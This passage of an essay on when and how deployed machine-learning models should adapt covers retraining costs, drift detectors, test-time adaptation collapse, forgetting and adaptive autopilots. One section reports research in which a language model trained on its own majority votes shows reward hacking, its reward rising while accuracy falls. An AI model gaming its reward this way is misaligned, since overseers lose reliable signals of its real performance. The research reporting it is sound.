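Premise 1 is the reason to adapt automatically. In the moderate case above, people who restored the exact value every 200 steps would do as well, on average, as the best adaptive estimate. Many models age slowly enough for people to keep up. In *X-split Argus* (2026), a click-prediction model with fixed parameters lost about 0.05 percentage points of its advantage over the existing system each day, as long as its information about each user stayed current. Its developers retrain it daily, though they expect more frequent updates to help. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) reports that a six-month-old model had lost 3.40 points of its gain. People could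 manage monthly or even weekly releases for models that age at this pace, but not the ten-minute updates that Yu and colleagues tested.

Adapting faster cannot fully make up for late signals. In the moderate case, a delay of 100 steps adds 100q, or 0.01, to the squared error at any step size, which doubles the lowest error the estimate can reach. Wrong signals do more lasting damage because the estimate settles on a wrong value.

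Payment fraud has both problems. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) notes that most research on learning from data streams nevertheless assumes immediate labels. On the card system that Nguyen and colleagues studied, a bank that counted every card not blocked within a day as safe would have mislabelled most new fraud as legitimate in its model's training data. Some methods avoid the wait by adapting without labels, but this leaves no direct evidence of whether the model was right.

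Forgetting (premise 3) is built into the running estimate. At η = 0.01, the influence of an observation halves every 69 updates, so for a shop with thousands of payments a month, the estimate would retain almost nothing from one December by the next. Embedding tables offer some protection because an update for one user leaves other users' rows unchanged, but the shared parameters lack this protection. Transformer describes how training a neural network on something new can overwrite what it learned before. To save memory, Monolith also deletes the embeddings of users and items that have been inactive for a set time.

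Premise 4 fails whenever the system's decisions determine which outcomes it can observe. If a recommender underestimates a new song after a few unlucky plays, it stops recommending the song, so few new plays arrive to correct the estimate. The bank has the same problem with payments it blocks. Frequent updates can make this worse by letting an early mistake affect the next round of data within minutes.

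Even a prompt, accurate label may measure the wrong thing. A company may want users who are still satisfied next month, but a click doesn't measure that. OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up ratings arose in a human-led update, and its testers had a chance to object. Testers would have much less time to do so if a model learned from ratings every hour. Criminals could also exploit the updates, for instance by making a series of harmless payments until the model treats their pattern as normal.

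Updating quickly also makes bad updates harder to catch. Monolith saves a full copy of its training parameters once a day to recover from machine failures, but a copy saved after a bad update would also contain the fault.

When the shop began sending amounts in pence, its £40 orders were recorded as 4,000. If the bank kept a running estimate of the shop's typical order with η = 0.1, ten of these orders would raise the estimate from £40 to about £2,600. An analyst who read the alarm the next morning could have the data feed repaired, but without a rollback the estimate would need 40 correct orders to fall below £80. While the estimate remained high, a fraudulent payment of £2,000 would look ordinary.

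## When to retrain, and what direct comparisons show

A bank's staff could probably retrain a fraud model every week if they did little else. Whether they should depends on how much retraining costs and how many errors it prevents. So the first premise in the case for automatic adaptation, that the world changes faster than people can retrain the system, is partly about how much money retraining takes.

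### The cost of retraining and the cost of waiting

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, added up the cost of errors and the cost of retraining over T periods, such as weeks:

C = eN(αR + p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T)

N is the number of predictions per period, e is the cost of one error, c is the cost of one retraining, and R is the number of retrainings. The cost c includes computing, staff time and the risks of a new release. The error rate in period t, p_t, depends on the model's age in that period. The ratio α = c/(eN) compares the cost of one retraining with the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong.

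Suppose a company makes 10,000 predictions a week, each error costs $1 and each retraining costs $5,000, so α is 0.5. The error rate is lowest just after a retraining and then rises by one percentage point a week, so errors cost $100 more each week than the week before. If the company retrains every k weeks, the extra errors cost an average of $50(k − 1) a week and retraining costs an average of $5,000/k a week. The company can change the sum of these two costs by choosing k.

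| Weeks between retrainings | Extra errors per week | Retraining per week | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 4 | $150 | $1,250 | $1,400 |
| 7 | $300 | $714 | $1,014 |
| 10 | $450 | $500 | $950 |
| 14 | $650 | $357 | $1,007 |
| 26 | $1,250 | $192 | $1,442 |

Retraining every ten weeks is best, but any interval from seven to fourteen weeks costs at most 7% more, so the company doesn't need to know its drift rate precisely. In general, the best interval is about √(2α/g), where g is the rise in the error rate per period (0.01 here). Because of the square root, the interval halves only when drift is four times as fast. If retraining costs $5,000, the best interval would fall to two weeks only if the error rate rose by about 25 points a week, and few models get worse that quickly.

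If automation cuts the cost of a retraining to $50, weekly retraining becomes best, and the total cost falls from $950 a week to $50. The company saves $900 a week because its staff were expensive, even though they were quick enough. It could instead automate the training and keep a human review, for a combined cost of, say, $1,000 per release. Retraining every four or five weeks would then be best, at a total of $400 a week, so the company would still get about three-fifths of the saving.

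The rest of the saving is easy to lose. If one automatic release in a hundred goes wrong and does $90,000 of damage, the expected loss is $900 a week, which cancels the whole benefit. Late labels also reduce what automation can achieve. If labels take four weeks to arrive, a newly retrained model is already four weeks out of date, which adds $400 a week in costs however often the model is retrained.

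Regol and colleagues also proved that the best number of retrainings is at most T − √(α/L), where L is the largest possible difference in error rate, on the same data, between two models trained in successive periods. In the example L is 0.01, so the limit is T − 7.1, and a company that will use its model for eight weeks or less should never retrain it. But the limit is loose. Calculating the costs directly shows that even one retraining doesn't lower the total cost unless the company plans to use the model for at least 15 weeks. Over a year, the limit is 44 retrainings, but the best number is four.

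Companies don't know future error rates and, Regol and colleagues note, usually have only 10 to 20 past models and datasets from which to predict them. The team's method fits a simple forecast to those past results, estimates the forecast's uncertainty, and uses both to decide whether to retrain. It beat existing methods on seven datasets, five of them real.

A single value of e is a simplification, since a bank loses much more from a missed £2,000 fraud than from a wrongly blocked £40 order. The formula also leaves out the cost of dealing with a changed model. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) examines how far a pricing model's structure changes when an insurer retrains it from scratch and selects its variables again. An insurer might reasonably accept slightly worse predictions to avoid explaining new prices to customers.

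### Schedules, thresholds and detectors

The simplest trigger for retraining is a schedule. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a program that predicts how fast AI training jobs will run on different hardware. A nightly job retrains it on the last 30 days of data, about 750,000 attempted jobs, and holds out the most recent day for testing. Some models train quickly enough to be retrained for every prediction. The system in *Online Prediction System for Proactive Autoscaling* (2026), which forecasts demand for computing services, fits a new linear model each time. This takes less than a second because each model has only about 192 data points. The linear model was also more accurate than the neural networks the system's developers tried.

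Scheduled retraining happens whether or not anything has changed. With an error threshold, a program tracks the average error over recent cases and starts retraining when it gets too high. The threshold can also apply to a measure that gives earlier warning. In *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption*, de Menezes Rebello (2026) triggers retraining when a gas-separation plant's performance moves far enough from its level after the last adjustment. Waiting until the plant broke one of its operating limits would mean running it out of specification while new data came in. An operator can also require the deviation to last for several cycles, which reduces false alarms but delays the response.

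The third kind of trigger is a statistical drift detector. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, is a common choice. It keeps a window of recent results, with 1 for each error and 0 for each correct prediction, and tries different ways of dividing the window into an older part of n₀ results and a newer part of n₁. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than a threshold ε, the program reports a change and drops the older part. The threshold is

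ε = √[(1/(2m)) · ln(4n/δ)], where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n is the total number of results, and δ sets the risk of a false alarm the operator accepts. The detector needs a lot of data to find a small change. With δ = 0.002 and a window of 500 results split evenly, ε is 0.235, so the error rate must change by more than 23 percentage points. With 10,000 results, a change of six points is enough.

A detector tests whether the error rate has changed, not whether retraining is worth its cost. Regol and colleagues found that detectors trigger retraining far too often when it is expensive, and that it is hard to choose a δ that suits a given cost.

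### Updating after every case, or retraining from time to time

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared all three triggers with never retraining across 3,933 simulated runs. In some runs the model also updated incrementally after every case, while in the others it stayed frozen between retrainings.

The model was a linear classifier, like Google's click predictor. Some of the data streams were synthetic, with 10,000 cases each, and the rule linking inputs to labels changed after case 5,000. The change was abrupt, gradual (spread over 1,000 cases) or recurring (the old and new rules alternated every 1,000 cases). Dasari also built streams of 50,000 cases from two real sources and imposed the same three patterns of drift on them. The sources were LUFlow, a record of harmless and malicious network traffic from Lancaster University, and 1.35 million loans from the lender LendingClub, labelled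 by whether the borrower defaulted.

Each stream allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. A new model went live 11, 105 or 520 cases after its retraining began, and extra tests used delays of 3 and 2,050 cases. During the delay, the old model kept making predictions and no other retraining could start.

The table gives average accuracy after the drift began. The first column of results is for a model that learned from every case and was never fully retrained. The other columns are for frozen models.

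| Data | Learned from every case | Frozen, retrained on a schedule | Frozen, error threshold | Frozen, ADWIN | Frozen, never retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 77.4% | 65.8% | 61.1% | 58.1% | 50.5% |
| LUFlow | 96.0% | 84.4% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 28.7% |
| LendingClub | 71.5% | 70.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 48.9% |

Adding full retrainings made no practical difference for models that learned from every case. Dasari made 54 paired comparisons between policies, including one of never retraining, and found no difference that was both more than two percentage points and large relative to the variation between runs. By the time a trigger started a retraining, the model had already adapted. On the loan data, scheduled retraining lowered accuracy slightly, to 70.2%, because the new model was trained on a small recent sample and lost some of what the old one had learned.

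For frozen models, 44 of the 54 comparisons showed a practical difference. On synthetic data with abrupt drift, scheduled retraining reached 70.3%, against 61.8% for the error threshold and 61.4% for ADWIN. With gradual drift it reached 71.2%, against 61.4% and 55.2%. Only recurring drift favoured the triggers, because a fixed schedule matches the changes only by chance. The error threshold scored 60.1% and the schedule 56.0%, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

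### Why the triggers lost to a calendar

Most of the retrainings triggered by the error threshold were wasted on noise. Dasari set the threshold at 27% for synthetic data, where the normal error rate was 23.8%, and averaged errors over the last 200 cases. An average over 200 cases at that error rate has a standard deviation of about three points, so a model performing normally would exceed the threshold about one time in seven. With the shortest of the three main delays, the program used all its allowed retrainings before the drift.

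Surprisingly, slower deployment raised accuracy after abrupt drift from 49.3% to 71.7%. With a delay of 520 cases, the program could not start another retraining for much of the early period, so it still had some retrainings left when the drift came. This is a good reason to set a minimum gap between retrainings, which would prevent most of the wasted retrainings without slowing deployment.

ADWIN had the opposite problem. Dasari used a window of 500 and δ = 0.002, as in the example above. With those values, the formula requires a change of more than 23 points. The abrupt drift raised a frozen model's error rate by about 27 points, only slightly more than that, and with some random streams the detector missed the change entirely. When the same rise was spread over 1,000 cases, the two halves of a 500-case window would differ by only about seven points. The detector still used 30% of its retrainings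 under gradual drift, so it was somewhat more sensitive in practice than this calculation suggests, but it missed most of its chances to help.

On fraud data, ADWIN raised too many alarms instead. Dasari considered using a public set of 590,000 card transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. In 51 of 54 trial configurations, ADWIN used up its allowance on false alarms before the drift point. Dasari attributes this to how erratic the errors are when one outcome is so rare. The distributions of 190 of the 428 inputs had shifted, but the model did not get consistently worse, so Dasari left the data out of the main experiments.

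The size of these gaps is a poor guide to ordinary deployments. The frozen model was right 28.7% of the time on a two-way choice, which is worse than chance, so the drift had largely reversed the right answers. The frozen fraud model that Tan and colleagues tested scored only about four points of F1 below its retrained counterpart over nine weeks. Dasari's design also favoured the incremental model, which could update thousands of times without penalty, while the frozen one could be retrained at most 20 times. Every label also arrived immediately after the prediction, whereas a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay. Dasari acknowledges that late labels would hurt the error threshold and ADWIN too, and that deep neural networks might behave differently from a linear model.

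### When labels are late and retraining costs money

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a program for maintaining a deployed model, with labels that arrive late and a charge for each retraining. The program retrains only if a detector has reported drift, at least 70% of the labels in the training window have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If there are signs of trouble but it can't yet retrain, it alerts a person and keeps the current model. A new model handles a fifth of the traffic at first and then all of it, and the program restores the old model if the new one does clearly worse.

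At the default settings, the full cycle with these precautions, from drift to an approved replacement, takes about 6,390 cases. Labels arrive 800 cases late, and the program waits for them once before retraining and once in each stage of testing, which accounts for 2,400 of those cases. If the world changes again before the cycle ends, the program never catches up.

The team compared the cautious program with six alternatives on 13 data streams, eight real and five with artificial changes. They had predicted that it would never do meaningfully worse than the others, but it sometimes did. When retraining was cheap, policies that retrained often came out ahead, although the overall differences in rank were not statistically significant. When retraining was more expensive, the cautious program beat all three of scheduled retraining, detector-triggered retraining and no retraining on four of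 the streams, each within a limited range of costs.

At the lowest setting, which counted a whole retraining as equal to one wrong prediction, removing the staged test improved the net result on 11 of the 13 streams. Retraining costs most organisations far more than that. In the company example, even automated retraining cost the equivalent of 50 errors, and human-led retraining cost the equivalent of 5,000. The scoring also counted every error equally, so it gave no extra credit for avoiding a single disastrous release. Sadeghian and colleagues did find that the program retrained before any real drift only an eighth to a third as often as the detector-triggered policy. Avoiding those early retrainings would be worth more to a company that pays people to check each release than it was in the scoring.

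A program can also learn when to retrain. On a dataset of 120,000 airline records, *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports that a learned policy had the highest average F1 and spent the least time on updates of any policy that retrained. This is weak evidence because accuracy averaged over the two outcomes stayed close to chance under every policy.

### Old products alongside new ones at Bosch

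Updating after every case looks less attractive when old patterns still matter. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of maintenance data from the German engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. When Bosch introduces a new configuration, the model has to learn from its data while still predicting well for the older ones, which remain in operation. The machines produce so much sensor data that a manufacturer often can't keep it all and retrain on it repeatedly.

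The study used continual learning methods, which train a model on new data while protecting what it learned earlier. It combined them with robust optimisation, which searches for decisions that still work reasonably well when the predictions are somewhat wrong. The alternatives included fine-tuning, which simply continues training on the new data, and online learning, or incremental updating. Other alternatives adapted a model from one configuration to another or used a separate model for each.

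Continual learning predicted better than the alternatives and led to lower maintenance costs, reducing cost-related indicators by more than 40%. One of those alternatives was online learning, which did well in Dasari's experiments. The results probably differ because the old rule never returned under Dasari's abrupt and gradual drift, so overwriting it did no harm. At Bosch, machines with older configurations are still running, and a model that overwrites what it learned about them makes worse predictions for those machines. Storage is also scarce at Bosch. A company that can keep all its data could retrain on everything and would need these methods less.

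### Language models

Retraining a large language model from scratch is so expensive that it would rarely be worthwhile under the cost formula. Developers can instead continue training the existing model on newer text. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes one successful method, in which developers raise the learning rate again and mix a small amount of the original training text with the new. Models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters learned from new text this way with almost no loss of performance on the old.

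Some evidence even favours continued training over training from scratch. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) reports that adapting a model to other languages with a mixture of old and new text gave better results than training new models. However, adapting a model to a new language is a different problem from keeping it up to date. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) points out that later web text repeats much of what earlier text contained, so updating a model over time should disrupt less of its existing knowledge than most tests of continual learning suggest.

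After this broad training, the best method depends on what has changed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight ways of updating language models under the same procedure, and none was best in every case. Methods that change the prompt adapted quickly but overwrote earlier abilities. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, kept old knowledge well but learned new things slowly. Reinforcement learning during use adapted best to changed facts, but it got worse when the rewards were noisy, as they usually are for a chatbot that learns from users' ratings.

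Stored memory can help too. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen parameters attempted 97 tasks that required knowledge its language model lacked. Without memory, it succeeded on 6.4% of attempts. Learning from its own experience raised this to about 10%, a small and uncertain gain with a 95% range of roughly one to seven points. Learning from instruction raised it to 17%. For tasks like these, someone who supplies the missing knowledge may help more than many rounds of unaided practice.

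### How quickly people would have to work

Dasari's delays are a rough test of whether slow releases matter. When the delay grew from 11 to 520 cases, frozen models retrained on a schedule lost less than one point of accuracy under abrupt and gradual drift, even though the longest delay made the most frequent schedule miss every other retraining. Under recurring drift they lost 4.9 points, because the old model was still in use for half of each 1,000-case phase. The effect of a slow release therefore depends on how long the release takes compared with how long a pattern lasts.

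The hospital model that Williams and colleagues studied changed slowly by this standard. Retraining it every three or six months removed much of the error in its bed forecasts, and people can easily keep to that schedule, so Premise 1 is false for that model. The premise is true for the recommender in which a tenth of the embedding parameters changed within ten minutes, and for the autoscaling system that fits a new model for every prediction, since nobody could approve each new model.

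Payment fraud is the difficult case because an attack can begin and end within a week, too fast for a monthly release. But when labels arrive two weeks late, as in Tan and colleagues' replay, any automatic update that depends on them is delayed too. Automatic updating has a clear advantage only when conditions change faster than people can release a new model but slowly enough for labels to arrive in time.

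| Condition | What did better | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Labels arrive at once and the model is simple | A small update after every case | Dasari, with artificial drift and no charge for updates |
| The model is frozen between a few retrainings, and drift is abrupt or gradual | A fixed schedule | Dasari |
| The model is frozen and old patterns keep returning | An error threshold, by a margin that was not statistically significant | Dasari |
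| Labels are late and retraining is very cheap | Frequent retraining | Sadeghian and colleagues, with no significant difference in overall rank |
| Labels are late and retraining is expensive | Cautious retraining with alerts and rollback | Sadeghian and colleagues, on four of 13 streams |
| A few past models exist from which to forecast errors | Retraining when the forecast justifies the cost | Regol and colleagues, on seven datasets |
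| Old products stay in use and past data are too large to keep | Continual learning that protects old knowledge | Feuerriegel, at one company |
| Facts change and a language model gets reliable rewards | Reinforcement learning during use | *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* |

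## Learning without correct answers, and why it collapses

Suppose a hospital replaces the scanner that digitises its tissue slides, and the new images come out slightly pinker. A model that finds tumours in the images may become less accurate that day, but nobody will know which slides it got wrong until pathologists have labelled a new set. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Tent* that the model has to keep making predictions in the meantime. The model's maker may also withhold the original training data for privacy or profit.

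Premise 2 in the case for automatic adaptation is that the system gets timely and correct signals of its errors. Without correct answers, it gets no such signals, so researchers have developed test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model using only the inputs it receives in use. These methods often work well at first, but over long periods many leave the model less accurate than if it had not been adapted.

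### Re-centring the inputs

The simplest method doesn't use the model's answers. Each layer of an image model turns the image into numbers called features. A normalisation layer puts each feature x on a common scale by subtracting its mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ, which gives x̄ = (x − μ)/σ. It then multiplies x̄ by a scale γ and adds a shift β. In a frozen model, μ, σ, γ and β all come from training.

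Say a feature averaged 10 in training, with a standard deviation of 4, but in fog it averages 6, with a standard deviation of 2. A value of 8 is high for a foggy image, but normalizing it with the training statistics gives −0.5, which is below average. If a program recomputes the mean and standard deviation from the latest batch of foggy images, the same value becomes +1.

Wang and colleagues tested this on small photographs with severe artificial damage, such as blur and noise. Re-centring alone cut the error rate from 40.8% to 17.3%. It is also fairly safe, because the program recomputes the statistics for each batch, so a mistake in one batch does not carry over to the next.

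### Making the model more confident

Tent, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed, adds a second step that does use the model's answers. It measures how undecided the model is by the entropy of its predictions:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when one class has probability 1. After each batch, Tent uses gradient descent to adjust γ and β to lower the average entropy. These scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions are more often right and damaged images make predictions less confident.

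But entropy contains no information about which answer is correct. Suppose the model gives a 60% probability of tumour to a slide without one. With two classes, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the model's score for tumour, and gradient descent on the entropy changes the score by z ← z + ηzp(1 − p). The score is positive whenever p is above 50%, so every step raises it. With a step size η of 1, the model's confidence in the wrong answer rises to 62% after one step and 90% after ten, while the entropy halves from 0.67 to 0.33. If a pathologist had supplied the label, the update rule in Google's click predictor would have lowered the probability from 60% to 45% in one step of the same size.

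Tent cannot change one slide's score without affecting others, because all images share γ and β. If the model is right about most of a batch, a change that makes the right answers more confident can also correct some of the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories with 15 kinds of artificial damage. The error rate was 49.9% with re-centring alone and 44.0% with Tent. But when they adapted a model trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

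### A test ten times as long

A street camera may record fog that turns to rain and then to darkness. The ImageNet-C tests restarted from the original model for each kind and severity of damage, so they could not show what happens over a long deployment. Researchers later joined the 15 kinds of damage into one stream of 750,000 images. Press, Schneider and colleagues argued in *RDumb* (2023) that even this stream was too short, and built a benchmark with 7.5 million images per run.

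Every image in their benchmark has two kinds of damage, one of which fades in small steps as the other grows. The team wanted any fall in accuracy to come from the adaptation and not from harder images, so they measured an unchanged model on more than 463 million damaged images and chose combinations of damage on which its accuracy stayed level. They made nine runs at each of three difficulty levels, on which the unchanged model scored about 34%, 17% and 2%.

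Press and colleagues counted a model as collapsed when its accuracy fell below that of the same model left unchanged. The table compares average accuracy on the older stream with accuracy on the new benchmark's medium level, which is about as difficult.

| Method | 750,000 images | 7.5 million images |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Re-centring only | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
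| CoTTA, which restores 0.1% of parameters at each step | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA, which skips very uncertain or repetitive predictions | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA, which also penalises moving far from the original parameters | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| ETA with a full reset every 1,000 steps | 46.5% | 38.9% |

Tent had already failed on the shorter stream, but ETA looked like the best published method there. Over the longer runs, ETA classified only about one image in ninety correctly. Three more methods also collapsed at the medium level. EATA did not collapse there, but on a vision transformer, a different type of network, it scored lower than the unchanged model (38.5% against 42.0%).

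The most accurate method was also the crudest. It reset all parameters to their original values every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. ETA reached its peak accuracy after about 200 steps, so it could recover quickly after each reset. The exact interval made little difference in a separate tuning test, where all the intervals the team tried between 500 and 2,000 steps gave results within one point of each other.

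Collapse is not inevitable. On a set of much smaller photographs in ten categories, Tent showed no collapse after 100 million images. A developer who tests on easy data like this could therefore miss the problem.

### How the collapse happens

Press and colleagues reproduced the collapse in a model with two classes and two inputs. One direction in the data separated the classes, and the damage added noise mostly at right angles to it. Giving more weight to either direction makes the scores larger, which lowers the entropy. With a noise variance of 4, the model settled at high accuracy. With a variance of 25, accuracy rose at first and then fell as the weights shifted towards the noise, while the entropy stayed low. The weights of a full-size model also grew, but not noticeably until after its accuracy had collapsed, so their size can't be used as an early warning.

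*ZeroSiam* (2025) describes two shortcuts that lower entropy without improving the answers. The model can make all its scores larger, or it can move all its predictions towards one dominant class. The risk is greater when the original model is weak.

In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) followed full-size image models through up to 50,000 steps. Lowering the entropy pulled the features of similar images into tighter clusters. At first the clusters stayed close to those the model had learned in training, and accuracy rose. Then they drifted away while continuing to tighten, and accuracy fell. The team also adapted the model using only the images it had initially misclassified. Its accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points when it used all the images. A model can therefore improve even when its starting answers are wrong, probably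 because it still groups similar images together.

The method fails when the groups are wrong. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trained a model on tissue slides from one hospital and adapted it to slides from others. About half of those other slides showed tumours. At one hospital, the unadapted model labelled 37% of images as tumours, and lowering the entropy raised this to 48%, close to the true share. At another, it labelled only 15% as tumours, and adaptation reduced this to zero. More than half of the tumour images were in the "normal" cluster before adaptation, and tightening that cluster pulled in the rest. Similarly, an ImageNet model labelled a quarter of foggy photographs as geysers before adaptation and 99.3% afterwards, when the true share was 0.2%.

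To prevent collapse, Nielen and colleagues weight each image in inverse proportion to how often the model predicts its class, so that a common prediction cannot dominate. Tent's accuracy had fallen to chance on many pairs of hospitals. With the weights, the model did not collapse on any pair, and average accuracy reached 96.5%, compared with 87.4% without adaptation.

This would work less well for a bank. If a fraud model blocks 5% of payments, each blocked payment would count 19 times as much as an approved one. Because fraud is so rare, at least 99% of the blocked payments would be genuine, so the update would mostly make the model more confident in its false alarms.

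The bank would also need a different definition of collapse, because a model that approved every payment would score higher on overall accuracy than a frozen model that caught some fraud and blocked some honest customers. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) has a better definition for this case, under which a model has collapsed if its probability of predicting some class falls to zero although cases of that class still occur.

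### Choosing when to reset

A fixed schedule resets the model whether or not it is close to collapse. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) compared accuracy in the ten batches before and after each reset, at the hardest level of the 7.5-million-image benchmark. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.6 points, while the others raised it by 4.3 points. On average, a reset immediately lowered accuracy by about two points, so its only benefit was preventing a later collapse. After a harmful reset, the model needed 214 batches to recover, about a fifth of the time until the next reset.

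The team's alternative measures how heavily each batch of predictions concentrates on a few classes. If the concentration exceeds its running average, the program resets the layers nearest the output, where damage tends to start. The greater the excess, the more layers it resets. A penalty also keeps important parameters near their values from earlier adaptation. About 38% of these resets still did harm, but the average loss was only 2.5 points, and recovery took 32 batches.

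Lim and colleagues then tested ROID, a 2024 adaptation method, with each kind of reset. At the hardest level, accuracy was 12.5% without resets, 15.4% with fixed resets and 22.2% with the new ones. When each kind of damage lasted for a random length of time, fixed resets did slightly worse than no resets (16.0% against 16.5%), while the new method scored 21.6%. The new method still got nearly four in five answers wrong, but the unchanged model got only 1.3% right on these images.

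Newer methods can still collapse in the long run. In the same comparison, PALM, published in 2025, scored 1.6% at the easiest level, where the unchanged model scored 33.9%. REM, also from 2025, was the most accurate vision transformer at the easy and medium levels. At the hardest level, however, it averaged 11.0%, below the unchanged model's 14.8%, and its results varied widely between runs.

Some methods avoid collapse partly by changing the model very little. The method in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) discards the most uncertain inputs and favours parameter values at which small changes do little harm. Its accuracy stayed above the unchanged model's at all three levels. But when Nielen and colleagues applied it to one type of network on four medical datasets, its accuracy on three of them matched the unadapted model's to one decimal place.

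### Language models that learn from their own votes

A language model can also learn from its own answers. In majority voting, it answers the same question many times, and a program rewards the most common answer as if it were correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that one round of training multiplies the odds of that answer by at most e^(1/β), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous version. If the odds double each round, an answer the model first gives 40% of the time rises to 57% after one round and 91% after four, whether or not it is right.

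He et al. trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, voting worked as well as training on the true answers. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, which is a form of reward hacking. Even with the most stable settings the team found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The team also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding low entropy instead of votes. For only three of them did this change whether the model's answer was right. For the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer.

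*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) is more favourable to voting. On five models, updates from votes agreed with updates from true answers as closely as two separate sets of true-answer updates did with each other, because errors on different problems largely cancel out. Similarly, in a study by He and colleagues, training on wrongly answered problems corrected the model's answers to others. Yet in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, too, training on true answers gave better final results, possibly because small differences between updates add up over a long run.

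Collapse also depends on the amount of data. In He and colleagues' tests, training on 128 problems or fewer never caused collapse, while training on 512 or more always did. Adapting the model to a set of 40 competition problems improved its accuracy without collapse. A deployed chatbot is probably closer to the tests with more data, because it keeps receiving new questions.

*Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (Hao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the votes more reliable by collecting them from many slightly altered copies of the model. This raised a small model's accuracy in mathematics from 5% to 27%, compared with 17% for the best rival method. In a 3,000-step run through three subjects, the model still got worse at mathematics after training moved on to other subjects, though more slowly than with the other methods.

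Text written by people is an exception, because the model's predictions can be checked immediately against the actual next word. In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) updated a four-billion-parameter model as it read such text. The updates raised the probability it gave to the correct next word by about 18% on average, whereas updates from text the model had generated itself made its predictions worse.

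### What a few labels can do

Premise 2 holds for a model that learns to predict the next word of human text, but not for one that learns only from its own confidence or votes. Even a few labels can limit the damage in the second case. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that a small set of problems with known answers is enough to choose when to stop training, before accuracy falls.

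The number of labels needed to detect a drop in accuracy depends on the size of the drop. If the hospital's tumour model fell from 87% accuracy to 50%, the level of chance, 100 newly labelled slides would make it obvious. Reliably detecting a drop from 87% to 84% would take about 2,000 labelled slides from before the change and 2,000 from after it. A hospital could probably label 100 slides every week.

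A random sample of 100 of the bank's payments would usually contain no fraud. But if the model stopped predicting fraud, it would also stop blocking payments, and the bank would notice that without labels.

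## Losing old knowledge and the ability to learn

A model can get worse even if every label is correct and arrives without delay. Updating it only on new cases can change parameters that older cases still depend on. This causes forgetting, which researchers call catastrophic when it is sudden and severe. Premise 3 in the case for automatic adaptation, that learning new patterns does not destroy old ones, can be false even for a model with two weights.

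### Forgetting with two weights

The model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Its weights are (2, 0), so for the input (1, 0) it gives 2, which is correct. From now on, every new case has the input (1, 1), for which the correct answer is 3, but the model gives 2.

Gradient descent raises both weights by the same amount, because both inputs equal 1. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move to (2.1, 0.1), then to (2.18, 0.18), and eventually settle at (2.5, 0.5). The model now gets the new case right, but it gives 2.5 for the old input (1, 0), whose correct answer is still 2.

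The weights (2, 1) would have been right in both cases. But the new data determine only the sum of the two weights, and gradient descent goes to the nearest pair that adds up to 3. In general, training can change parameters that recent data do not determine, even if the model needs them for older cases. The model's error on recent cases is zero, so a monitor that tracks only recent errors would miss the damage. For example, a bank whose fraud model lost its knowledge of Christmas shopping this way would not find out until December.

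### Parameter drift in autopilots

Engineers faced a closely related problem decades earlier in adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own settings while it runs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field to the 1950s, when designers wanted autopilots for aircraft that flew in too wide a range of conditions for one fixed setting. An early method, the MIT rule of 1958, used gradient descent to reduce the gap between the aircraft's response and the desired one.

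Adaptive flight control systems were risky to fly. NASA's *The X-15 3-65 Accident* describes the 1967 accident that destroyed the only X-15 research aircraft with such a system and killed its pilot, Michael Adams. That aircraft was also the only X-15 with advanced pilot displays, so comparing it with the others can't by itself show that adaptation was to blame.

During the 1970s, engineers worked out how to make adaptive controllers stable under ideal conditions. In the 1980s they found that modest disturbances could still make the parameters drift. Suppose an aircraft's controller has one parameter, its gain, which sets how strongly it corrects errors. Every second, the controller raises the gain by 0.1 times the squared error. A large error makes the corrections stronger until the error shrinks. But the gain never falls, because a squared error is never negative, and constant sensor noise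 keeps pushing it up. If noise leaves an error of about 0.1, the gain rises by 0.001 a second, or 3.6 an hour, even when the aircraft is flying well. Eventually the corrections become strong enough to make the aircraft oscillate.

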